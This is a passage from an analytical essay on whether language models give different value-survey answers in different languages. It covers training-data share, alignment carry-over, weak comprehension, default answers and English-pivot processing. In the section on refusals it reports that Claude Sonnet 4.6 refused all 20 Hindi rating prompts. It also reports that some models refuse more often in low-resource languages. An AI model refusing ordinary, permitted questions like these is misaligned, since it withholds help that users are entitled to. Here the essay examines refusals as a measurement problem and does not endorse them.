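To check the method, Takase and Honda applied it to Llama 2, whose developer did publish the proportions. The estimated and published rankings of languages agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. This supports the method's estimated order of the languages more than its exact percentages.

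If the estimates are even roughly right, the amount of text a language has on the web can be a poor guide to its share of a particular model's training data. Common Crawl has about four times as much English as Russian, but Llama 3.1's training data may have had 230 times as much. If having little text relative to English leads to small shifts, we would expect them in Russian as well as in Swahili.

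The prediction changes if the absolute amount of text matters. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1 was trained on 274 billion tokens (fragments of text) in Japanese. A language with Swahili's 0.0015% share of the same data would have about 230 million. Llama 3.1 could well have learned Japanese attitudes from 1.8% of its data and almost nothing about Swahili speakers.

Takase and Honda also tested the effect of additional text in one language. They compared four models that Japanese groups had further pretrained on Japanese with the original versions. One of these, Llama 3.1 Swallow, was trained on about 210 billion additional Japanese tokens. It scored 58.3 on one set of questions about Japan, against 30.7 for the original, and 65.5 against 27.5 on another. Three of the four adapted models improved on their originals, and the exception had the least additional Japanese text.

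Across a wider set of models, scores on mathematics and general knowledge in Japanese rose with the logarithm of total training computation, whatever the language of the text, while scores on Japanese culture followed only the computation used for Japanese text. The models had apparently learned to solve problems in Japanese from English text, but had not learned much about Japan from it.

This fits the third premise, but computation spent on Japanese explains only 57% of the variation in the cultural scores. The questions also tested factual knowledge, and a model can give the right date for a Japanese festival while its answers about religion stay the same as in English.

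The amount of public text in a language is a weaker predictor of performance for commercial models. Hakimov and colleagues had nine models play dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain related words. For the seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, the correlation between performance and the amount of crawled text was 0.72. For the two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, it was 0.03 and 0.06. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 in Maltese and 91.8 in English, while the open-weight Mistral Large 3 scored 12.3 in Maltese and 54.6 in English.

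Skill at games differs from stated values, and the commercial models may have been trained on private or artificially generated text in these languages. But when a researcher finds no relation between the amount of web text in a language and value shifts in a commercial model, the reason may be that web text is a poor measure of the model's training data.

### Web presence and accuracy

In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi and colleagues found a strong relation between the amount of web text in a language and the accuracy of a model's answers to value questions. They used 94 questions from the World Values Survey and 21 country-language pairs, such as Nigeria and Hausa. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each question in the local language, told the models to answer as a citizen of the country, and averaged three runs. They counted the average as an error if it differed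 from the human mean by at least half of that mean.

GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the lowest-resource languages as for the highest-resource ones. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% of the variance in GPT-4 Turbo's.

Swahili and Hindi did not fit the trend. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that this is because English is widely used in Kenya and India, which implies that the model did better in these languages than their web share would predict. This explanation fits poorly with their other results. English is also an official language of Nigeria and Zimbabwe, yet Hausa and Shona were among the languages with the largest errors.

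The two percentages are imprecise. With only 21 languages, a 95% confidence interval around the 44% runs from roughly 10% to 72%. Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate even though its share of websites was as large as Indonesian's. Including it would probably have weakened the relation.

Their rule for counting errors is also stricter when the human mean is low. On a ten-point scale, an answer of 3 is an error if the mean is 2, but an answer of 5 is not an error if the mean is 8, even though it is three times as far from the mean. On many of the survey's ethical questions, respondents rate whether something is justifiable, on a scale where 1 means "never". In a country where most people condemn divorce or abortion, the mean is near 1, so even a small deviation by the model counts as an error. Ethical values were one of three subjects on which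 the low-resource languages had distinctly higher error rates, and the scoring rule may have produced part of that gap.

Even a perfect measure of error would not show how large the value shift is. Suppose Hausa speakers average 3 on a question and the model answers 6 in Hausa. The error is three points whatever the model answers in English, but the value shift depends on the English answer. If the model also answers 6 in English, the shift is zero. If it answers 9 in English, switching to Hausa moves it three points towards Hausa speakers, and if it answers 4, switching moves it two points away from them.

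Kazemi and colleagues did not also ask each country's questions in English, so their data can't distinguish between these cases. Their result could arise even if the prompt language had no effect. Error rates would still rise as web share fell if people in countries with little web text disagreed more with the model's English answers. And because every prompt contained a country label, the model could have given different answers for Nigeria and Japan using only English text about Nigerians and Japanese people.

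Comparing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o is more informative because the amount of text on the web was the same for both. From the first model to the second, error rates in low-resource languages fell by about 10 percentage points relative to those in high-resource languages. A change in how OpenAI built or trained the model must have caused this improvement, so GPT-4 Turbo had not reached whatever limit scarce web text places on accuracy.

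### Carry-over from English inside the model

Researchers can examine the second premise, that associations from English affect other languages, by looking inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

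Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, did this for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness. To find the direction for harmfulness, they paired harmless requests with harmful ones, such as a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and one for a tutorial on making a bomb. They averaged the differences between the activations for the two kinds of request, then repeated the procedure with machine translations, covering 16 languages in all. They used three model families: Llama 2, trained mostly on English text; Qwen, trained mostly on English and Chinese; and BLOOMZ, trained on a more even mixture.

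They then used the direction from one language to sort pairs of texts in another. In Llama 2 and Qwen, directions from the dominant languages tended to work in other languages at least as well as those languages' own directions, while the reverse was less common. In BLOOMZ, concepts transferred more evenly both ways, except that for languages with extremely little text, transfer was still mainly inward from other languages. This one-way transfer is what we would expect from the second premise.

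Xu and colleagues compared the directions for different languages by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model, the directions were least similar to the others in the four languages with the least training text: Tamil (0.50% of the text), Telugu (0.19%), Swahili (0.015%) and Chichewa (0.00007%). This is the opposite of what the argument from scarce text implies, because if a low-resource language simply inherited its associations from English, its directions should be close to the English ones.

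Noise could account for both results. When a model has been trained on little text in a language, it probably represents a concept less cleanly, and the estimated direction contains more random error. That error would lower the similarity to English and make the English direction better than the local one at sorting local texts. But Xu and colleagues found that differences in how well the model recognises concepts in each language don't fully determine which way concepts transfer.

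The experiment is only indirect evidence about value shifts. The models are several generations old, and every text was a translation from English. Xu and colleagues deliberately set aside cultural differences. A model that recognises a Tamil request for bomb-making instructions as harmful could still give any answer to a Tamil question about divorce.

### Thin alignment training

Scarce data could also make shifts larger. Alignment training, like pretraining, uses mostly English material. English made up most of GPT-4's data at both stages, according to the OpenAI technical report quoted in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. Anthropic has suggested that consistent values may be easier to train in languages with abundant data. If alignment training changes a model's English answers but only partly carries over to Burmese, its answers in the two languages will diverge.

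The earlier formula needs another term for this. Let *a* be the change that alignment training makes to the English answer, and *t* the fraction of it that carries over to the local language:

value shift = *d* × *n* / (*n* + *k*) − (1 − *t*) × *a*

Suppose a model would answer 5 in English after pretraining alone, and alignment training raises this to 8, so *a* is 3. Take a language with so little text that the first term is practically zero. If alignment training carries over completely, the model also answers 8 in that language and there is no value shift. If only 40% carries over, it answers 6.2, which is a substantial raw shift of 1.8 even though the text in that language contributed no values of its own.

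Such a shift can look like cultural knowledge. If the human mean is 7 in the United States and 3 in the country where the language is spoken, the directed shift is (6.2 − 8)/(3 − 7), or 0.45. The model seems to have moved almost halfway towards the local population, but it has only lost part of the effect of its alignment training. This misreading is a particular risk when alignment training makes a model's answers more liberal and the local population is more conservative than the American one. A positive directed shift in a low-resource language therefore does not show that the model learned anything from text in that language.

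Alignment training may carry over less well to lower-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety measures were less effective in these languages, and their own experiment suggests a reason. They looked for the *assistant axis*, a direction in a model's activations that separates its ordinary behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when playing a role. They gave Qwen3-32B the same 50 questions in each of 31 languages, both without a role and with instructions to play one of 30 characters, such as a hacker or a shaman. They then subtracted the average activations during role play from the average without a role.

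The axis pointed in a different direction in each language, and it differed more from the English axis in languages with less training text. Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.846 in high-resource languages, 0.777 in medium-resource languages and 0.577 in low-resource languages. Spanish was highest at 0.911 and Swahili lowest at 0.378. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size would have a similarity close to zero, so even the Swahili axis partly aligns with the English one. The axis was also shorter in lower-resource languages, so the assistant and the characters were less distinct.

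Random error explains little of this. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, the two English axes had a similarity of 0.969 and the two Swahili axes 0.886. If the errors in each run are independent, dividing by the square root of the product of these figures removes their effect:

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

The corrected similarity is still far below that of Spanish. The correction can't remove errors that both runs share, such as a poor translation into Swahili.

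Poor role play is not the main cause either. Qwen fully adopted the character in 82% of its responses in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones, and the researchers built the axis from only the fully in-character responses. When they used all the responses instead, the rank correlation between similarity and Common Crawl share stayed at 0.774. They found the same trend in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and a weaker one in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

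Chinese is the exception to the general trend, in which languages with more training text are more similar to English. It has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl in the set, but its similarity to English is only 0.621, and its axis is the longest. Of the 30 languages, Chinese best fits the argument from scarce text, according to which a language should differ from English when it has plenty of material of its own. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's training on politically sensitive subjects may have given it a partly different persona in Chinese.

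These are differences in geometry, but a model could have different axes in two languages and still give the same survey answers in both. They also do not show that alignment training is responsible, since descriptions of assistants in the pretraining text may differ between languages.

Weeber and colleagues tested the carry-over directly, though only in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They asked models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. In the six models that answered consistently enough to analyse, no language differed significantly from English in overall left-right position, but the answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than the English ones.

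Similar answers might be a coincidence, so the researchers changed the models' opinions in English and checked whether their answers in other languages changed too. They trained Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on statements from English-language party manifestos, making a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model. The answers in all five languages moved by almost the same amount, which means *t* in the formula was close to 1.

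This result is compatible with weak carry-over to Swahili, because all five languages are high-resource and culturally close. Weeber and colleagues cite a study in which training in English against social bias also worked in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. But some non-Western languages have plenty of text, so that finding may not apply to low-resource languages. To measure *t* for those, someone would have to repeat the manifesto experiment with questions in languages such as Swahili, Burmese and Javanese, and divide the change in each language by the change in English.

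### Wealth, script and cultural distance

Languages with little text also differ from others in ways that could produce a trend that looks like an effect of scarce text. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for income per person or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries. Hakimov and colleagues point out that richer economies produce more web text. Wealth may also affect alignment training, because developers have a commercial reason to collect better data and do more testing in the languages of rich customers.

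Differences in cultural distance from the United States can hide an effect of scarce training text or create a false one. In Kharchenko and colleagues' list of countries, the average distance from the American individualism score was 21 points for the high-resource languages and 32 for the low-resource ones. Suppose that local text had a weight of 0.5 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. The raw shifts would be almost equal, at 0.5 × 21 = 10.5 points and 0.33 × 32 = 10.6 points, even though scarce text had reduced the model's response to the local culture by a third.

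Script seems less important, at least for the assistant axis. Nine of the ten medium-resource languages that Yoo and colleagues tested use a non-Latin script, as do seven of the nine low-resource ones. Script therefore can't easily explain why the medium-resource group is so much closer to English. Swahili, the language least similar to English in these tests, uses the Latin alphabet.

Models also split words into more tokens in languages with little text. Hakimov and colleagues counted about 1.4 tokens per word in English and 3.0 in Maltese. Yoo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens and, separately, for how similar a language's basic vocabulary is to English. A language's share of Common Crawl still predicted the similarity of its axis, although the number of tokens also had an effect. Their study did not control for wealth or cultural distance.

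A better choice of languages would separate some of these factors. Icelandic, Irish and Maltese have little text but wealthy speakers, while Indonesian and Vietnamese have much more text but speakers with lower incomes. If scarce text keeps answers close to those given in English, shifts should be smaller in the first three languages, after allowing for how much each population's values differ from those of English speakers. If wealth matters instead, the two groups should differ in ways the amount of text does not predict.

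Continued pretraining allows a better-controlled test, because it changes the amount of text while the language, its script and its speakers stay the same. Researchers could give the same survey to Llama 3.1 and its Japanese adaptation, in both English and Japanese, and see whether the value shift between the two languages is larger in the adaptation. They would need versions without new alignment training, because otherwise the alignment would change along with the amount of text. The test would be more valuable in a low-resource language, and suitable models are starting to appear. Jacaranda Health, for example, released UlizaLlama, an open Swahili model, in 2023.

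## Weak comprehension and default answers

A model trained on little text in a language may also fail to understand the questions. Here, a model understands a question if its answer depends on the question's meaning, as a fluent speaker's would. A model that doesn't understand a question usually answers anyway, rather than asking for clarification as a person could, and its answer can look exactly like one based on that meaning.

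### How a misunderstood question gets a valid answer

The answer scale and the instruction to reply with one number are probably the easiest parts of a survey prompt to process, because they hardly vary between prompts. A model that understands only these parts still assigns a probability to every number on the scale and outputs one. The researcher's program records that number, but the record doesn't show whether the question influenced it.

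When a model understands a question poorly, it gives a default answer that depends on habits from training. This may be the midpoint, the first option or, on a sensitive subject, whatever sounds acceptable. Alignment training makes such answers more likely to look valid. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares survey experiments on people and on models, base models (those with pretraining only) gave invalid answers much more often than models trained to follow instructions. A high rate of valid answers may therefore show only that a model has learned the format.

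### What default answers do to the average

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers to a question reflect comprehension and average *v*, while the rest are default answers that average *d*. The mean answer is then

*m* = *p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Suppose a model fully understands a question in English and answers 8 on a 10-point scale. In the local language, it understands the question only 40% of the time, so *p* is 0.4.

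| Answer with comprehension (*v*) | Default (*d*) | Mean answer | Raw shift | Raw shift if *p* were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8, same as English | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.5, the midpoint | 4.9 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, the first option | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 8 | 5.5, the midpoint | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Weak comprehension reduces the shift from 4 to 1.6 when the default equals the English answer, but only to 3.1 when the default is the midpoint. When the default is the first option, the shift grows to 5.8. In the last row, a shift of 1.5 appears even though the model would give the same answer in both languages if it understood both. If the human means were 7 in the United States and 3 in the local population, the directed shift would be (6.5 − 8)/(3 − 7), or about 0.38. The model would seem to have moved more than a third of the way towards the speakers, although the change does not reflect any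 cultural difference.

Subtracting the English answer *e* from both sides shows why the rows differ:

*m* − *e* = *p* × (*v* − *e*) + (1 − *p*) × (*d* − *e*)

The first term is the shift that full comprehension would produce, multiplied by *p*. The second is the distance from the English answer to the default, and its weight grows as comprehension falls. If the model does not understand a language at all, the shift is *d* − *e*, whatever the speakers believe. So weak comprehension reliably produces a small shift only when the default is close to the English answer.

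The default may lie near the English answer because it comes from English, in which case this explanation is hard to tell apart from the carry-over that scarce text would cause. The two may also be close by coincidence. Suppose a model answers 6 in English when asked whether divorce is justifiable, and would answer 2 in the local language if it understood the question. With *p* at 0.4 and a midpoint default, its mean local answer is 4.1, so the shift from English is 1.9 instead of 4. On a question about equal rights that the model would answer with 10 in both languages if it understood, the same weak comprehension gives a local mean of 7.3 and a shift of 2.7 instead of zero. A low-resource language could thus have the smallest shifts or the largest, depending on which kind of question makes up most of the survey.

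### Which default answers models give

Models do not share one default answer. Didenko and colleagues review a test on 1,000 four-option questions in which LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%. They also cite work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers move towards uniformly random choices after a correction for the order and labels of the options. Uniformly random choices on a 10-point scale average 5.5, so a model can have a midpoint default in the formula without choosing the middle of the scale more often than other points.

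The order of answer options can have a large effect on survey scales. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale shifted a small model's mean answers, measured from 0 to 1, by about 0.20 toward the later options. If the model always chose the last option when it defaulted, a fifth of its answers would have been defaults. Earlier research cited in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) traces order bias to cases where a model is uncertain between its top choices. If so, the order of the options should matter more in languages that a model understands poorly.

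Models can also favour one answer to yes-or-no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), replacing a neutral choice between A and B with an English yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. People, by contrast, tend to agree too readily. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

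Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found that models' habit of favoring "yes" or "no" is stronger in some languages than in others, so it matters more to a comparison between languages than a uniform habit would. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, about short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. To separate the judgment from the habit, they asked each question with opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Suppose a model condemns Finn in 60% of replies to the first wording and 80% of replies to the second. The judgment is the average, 70%. The bias is half the difference, (60 − 80) / 2 = −10 percentage points, and a negative figure means a preference for "no".

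All 48 combinations of model and language had this preference for "no", which averaged −11 points. Its size depended mainly on the particular combination. A researcher who used only one of the wordings could therefore find a value shift between two languages even if the model's judgments were the same in both.

Negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" were harder to score, because "yes" can confirm the negative in Japanese but usually contradicts it in German or French. When Huang and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the opening "yes" or "no", the result contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31.3% of replies, compared with 3.3% for plain questions. In most of these cases the model's answer was clear enough, but the scoring was wrong.

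With the habits averaged out, a model's judgments in two languages differed by about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.15 between two different models answering in the same language. But none of the six languages is low-resource, so the study doesn't measure how strong these habits are in Swahili or Burmese.

### Refusals and missing answers

A refusal is also a default answer if the model would give it regardless of the question. It can distort a comparison even when the model understands the language well. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a 2026 forum post, asked four models to rate subjects such as abortion, religion and democracy from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. It asked each model 20 times in each of four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi, and in the other languages it rated nearly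 everything between about 60 and 70.

The Hindi result depends on how the refusals are scored. Leaving them out removes Hindi from the comparison. Recording them as the midpoint, 50, would create a shift of about 15 points on nearly every subject, whereas the standard deviation of Sonnet's ratings across languages averaged 4.2. Neither method measures values. Weak comprehension probably didn't cause the refusals, because the same model took part in thousands of ordinary Hindi conversations in Anthropic's study. All 20 refusals could also have a single trigger, such as a phrase in the translation.

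Sonnet's ratings in the other languages may also be a default. A rating of about 65 for every subject is a safe answer, and a model that gives it in every language will have small value shifts at every resource level. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 varied more between languages, with average standard deviations of 6.9 and 6.0, and tended to rate homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower in Arabic. The post's author cautions that the difference between larger and smaller models was not statistically significant.

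Refusals may be somewhat more common in low-resource languages, but the evidence is limited. In *HealMed* (2026), a test on medical questions, GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the time in Zulu (eight of 400 replies), 1.5% in Swahili, and never in English or German. GPT-5.4 hardly ever refused, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. *Kaleidoscope* (2025), which used exam questions with images, found that unanswered questions were concentrated in medium- and low-resource languages. For example, the open model Pangea-7B left 452 questions unanswered in Telugu. The commercial models also left many English questions unanswered, mostly on health, because of their developers' policies. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 refused only English prompts.

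The form of the question affects how often models refuse. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) describes tests of eight models' preferences between outcomes. When the models had to state an exchange rate between two outcomes, 71.9% of the replies were valid and 8.6% were refusals. In a gentler format with verbal grades, 92.3% of the replies were valid.

Prompt framing can also produce unusable answers, even when the language stays the same. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a Llama model gave usable answers 99.99% of the time when the prompt described a survey respondent in the first person, but only 77.28% when it used the third person. Some unusable answers contained computer code, some listed the whole answer scale, and others gave numbers far above the scale's maximum. A high rate of unusable answers in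 a language is therefore a reason to suspect weak comprehension, but doesn't prove it.

### How well models understand different languages

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of comprehension in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*. They used 40 short puzzles in 12 languages, which native-speaking linguists adapted from English. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Three models (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3) and 480 people, 40 for each language, had to answer in one word.

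People were right between 94% and 98% of the time in every language. The models varied much more:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Arabic | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

Suppose a model correctly answers every puzzle it understands and guesses right half the time on the rest. If it understands a share *p* of the puzzles, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, so *p* is twice the accuracy minus 1. For GPT-4o, *p* is 0.88 in Spanish, 0.64 in English and 0.18 in Japanese. The share of survey questions it understands is probably much higher, because the puzzles are designed to make it hard to keep track of who did what to whom.

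Comprehension did not consistently improve with the amount of text available in a language. GPT-4o did better in Catalan than in English, and all three models did worst in Japanese, which has one of the largest shares of the web. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that a non-Latin script combined with limited data explains the poor results in Greek and Japanese. This explanation fits Japanese badly because Japanese has so much text. GPT-4o also scored 89% in Chinese, which uses a non-Latin script too. A language's resource level therefore does not reliably predict how well a model comprehends it. The study also includes no South Asian or sub-Saharan African languages, which matter most to the hypothesis.

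Kharchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave collectivist advice in Japanese, and it may have given some of that advice because it misread the dilemmas. But ordinary requests for advice are easier to follow than these puzzles, and the models in the comprehension test are well behind current ones. Huang and colleagues tested newer models in six languages, including Japanese, and the models' judgments of the same stories correlated at 0.88 on average between languages. That would be surprising if the models barely understood Japanese.

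For languages with very little text, the clearest evidence is about exam questions. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave 1,347 multiple-choice questions to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered medicine, religion, mathematics and logic, in professional translations. The models had to reason step by step and then mark one letter, and an answer counted as valid if it contained both some reasoning and a marked choice. In English 97% of answers were valid, and in Yoruba, a West African language, 35% were. Combining these rates with the accuracy of the valid answers gives the outcome for every 100 questions:

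| Language | No valid answer | Valid but wrong | Valid and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 32 | 65 |
| Arabic | 8 | 46 | 46 |
| Bengali | 23 | 43 | 34 |
| Swahili | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Yoruba | 65 | 24 | 11 |

The valid Yoruba answers were right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Yet the models assigned an average probability of 93% to the option they chose, compared with 99% in English. A researcher could hardly tell from these probabilities that most of the Yoruba answers were little better than guesses.

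Survey questions about values have no right answers that would reveal the problem, so the treatment of invalid answers becomes critical. Suppose a model's valid answers average 8 in both English and Yoruba, and the researcher records invalid answers as the midpoint of the scale, as Zhong and colleagues did. With the validity rates above, the means would be 7.9 in English and 6.4 in Yoruba, and the scoring rule would account for the entire gap of about 1.5 points. Dropping the invalid answers would avoid this, but only a third of the Yoruba answers would remain, and they would not be a random sample.

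Part of the failure comes from answer formatting. Aya Expanse produced a valid Yoruba answer only 4% of the time and Qwen2.5 69% of the time, so the average depends heavily on which models are included. A model can also understand a question and answer wrongly because it doesn't know the fact. These are small models from 2024 and 2025. In tests by Hakimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 played dialogue games as well in Maltese as in English, so weak comprehension is a more plausible explanation for small open models than for the largest commercial ones.

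Resck and colleagues also replaced one word of the model's own reasoning with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this changed the probability of the chosen answer for 4% of items in English and 35% in Yoruba. When a model has less knowledge, its answer depends more often on the exact preceding words. The same could well be true of value questions, in which case answers in low-resource languages would vary more with incidental wording and have a higher noise floor.

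### Cultural difference or error

When a model's moral judgments differ between languages, it may have adapted to the speakers or made more mistakes in some languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by testing 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish on four collections of moral problems. In one collection, UniMoral, the dilemmas and human judgments come from speakers of each language and are not translated. A model that adapted to its users should agree with Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as it agrees with English speakers in English.

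The models' agreement with the speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These are weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise a model for neglecting either of the two possible choices. If each choice were right equally often, random choices would score about 0.5, and a model that always made the same choice would score 0.33, almost exactly the Hindi figure. The Hindi result could therefore come from default answers, though replies that the researchers' program could not read might lower the score in the same way.

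Farid and colleagues also compared the models' choices with the moral concerns of the human respondents, such as care, fairness and authority. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of these concerns helped predict what the models chose. The test used only 194 dilemmas per language, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

One of their examples looks much more like a misreading than a cultural difference. Someone who usually exercises with a trainer has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. Asked whether this is reasonable, the model said yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it called the decision unreasonable, saying that the trainer can no longer train effectively and there is no point in continuing with her. This reason supports stopping, so it contradicts the verdict. In Hindi the model produced no readable verdict.

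Some evidence points the other way. Qwen3.5-27B's explanations appealed most often to duty in Hindi and to consequences in the other five languages. Farid and colleagues connect this with research on the importance of duty in South Asian ethics. But Hindi also had the lowest overall agreement with human judgments, and a model that had picked up a Hindi-speaking outlook would probably agree more with Hindi speakers.

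The evidence from model size is mixed. If the gap between languages comes from weak comprehension, it should narrow as models become more capable. It did in the Qwen3.5 family, where Arabic and Hindi gained most between the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. In the Gemma 4 family, however, both languages did worse in the largest model than in some of the smaller ones.

Error seems the better explanation for much of the variation in these models. This fits poorly with the claim that weak comprehension keeps value shifts small, because the errors made the models' judgments diverge between languages, which would appear as larger raw shifts.

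### Checks that expose default answers

Reversing the options is the cheapest check. If a default depends on position, then on a 10-point scale a default of *d* becomes 11 − *d* when the scale runs the other way, while an answer that reflects comprehension stays the same:

*m*_original − *m*_reversed = (1 − *p*) × (2*d* − 11)

The model that picks the first option whenever it doesn't understand, with *v* = 4 and *p* = 0.4, has a mean of 2.2 with the original order and 7.6 with the reversed one. The difference is −5.4, and since *d* is 1, the formula gives 1 − *p* = 0.6. A researcher who knew that the default was the first option could recover both *p* and *v* from the two means.

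Averaging the two orders does not remove the default answers. It gives 4.9, the same as a midpoint default would, because the average of *d* and 11 − *d* is always 5.5. Averaging opposite wordings of a yes-or-no question has the same problem. Reversing the options also fails to detect a model that picks the midpoint, because its answers look the same in either order. Huang and colleagues found that reversal does not remove another bias, a preference for whichever term the question mentions, so opposite wordings are also necessary.

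Repeated samples are of limited use because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. In the comprehension test, Grok-3 gave more consistent answers than people did in nine of the 12 languages, including Japanese, where it was right only 59% of the time. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from one sample to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Paraphrases and second translations are a better test, because an answer based on comprehension should stay the same when the wording changes. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French versions of their questionnaire with machine translations, the wording changed in 55 of the 62 Spanish items. The models' answers to the two versions still correlated at between 0.93 and 0.97 in nearly every case. A much lower correlation in Burmese would suggest that the model was responding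 to something other than the meaning. A high correlation would be less conclusive, because a model that always chose the first option would also give the same answers to both versions.

Only questions with known answers can detect a default that is both stable and central. Researchers who survey people already use them. For *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which asked speakers of 14 languages about the morals of stories, a fluency question and an attention check led to the exclusion of about 15% of responses. For a model, the control questions should use the survey's own scale and vocabulary. One could write that Amina thinks divorce is never justifiable, and ask which number from 1 to 10 matches her view. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the scale, any fixed default will be right one time in ten, and

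*p* = (accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9

An accuracy of 46% would mean that *p* is 0.4. Item-response models, which estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, do this more rigorously. To estimate *d*, a researcher can submit the scale with a blank or meaningless question and record the model's answer.

None of this works unless researchers also publish the share of invalid answers for each language, with refusals, evasions and unreadable replies counted separately. With *p* and *d* in hand, they can solve the first formula for the answer that full comprehension would have given:

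*v* = (*m* − (1 − *p*) × *d*) / *p*

Dividing by *p* magnifies every error in the mean. An error of 0.2 points becomes 0.5 when *p* is 0.4 and 2 when *p* is 0.1, so the correction is least reliable in languages with a low *p*, where it is also largest.

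## Processing through English

A model may understand a Javanese question well and still answer it much as it would in English, because it relies on an English pivot. People often say that such a model "thinks in English", but the phrase can refer to three separate claims:

1. In the model's middle layers, the representation of a word's meaning is close to the English word, whatever the prompt language.
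2. The model writes out its reasoning in English before it answers.
3. Researchers translated the test questions from English, and the translations keep the assumptions of the English version.

Translated questions could also make value shifts look small, but this would be an effect of the test rather than of an English pivot in the model.

### How researchers read the middle layers

After the last layer, a model uses its activations for the final token of the prompt to calculate how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A technique called the *logit lens* makes this calculation early:

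1. Give the model a prompt and record the activations *h* for the final token after each layer.
2. Take the matrix *U* that the model applies after its last layer, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Multiply *U* by *h* to get a score for every token, and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. See which tokens are the most probable and which language they belong to.

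This is possible because *h* has the same length after every layer. The result shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. One type of prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. Llama 2 produced the Chinese word for flower, but in its middle layers the most probable token was the English word "flower".

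In the first 40 of the largest version's 80 layers, the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English version of the correct word was the most probable, and the Chinese version overtook it only in the last ten layers. English also came first when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence, which involves no translation.

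Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the method from single words to whole sentences and to four newer models. Each model generated 720 sentences from prompts in languages including French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word in a sentence, the researchers checked whether its English equivalent had appeared when they applied the lens to the layers. The results for Mandarin were:

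| Model | Languages in training, as listed by Schut and colleagues | Words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

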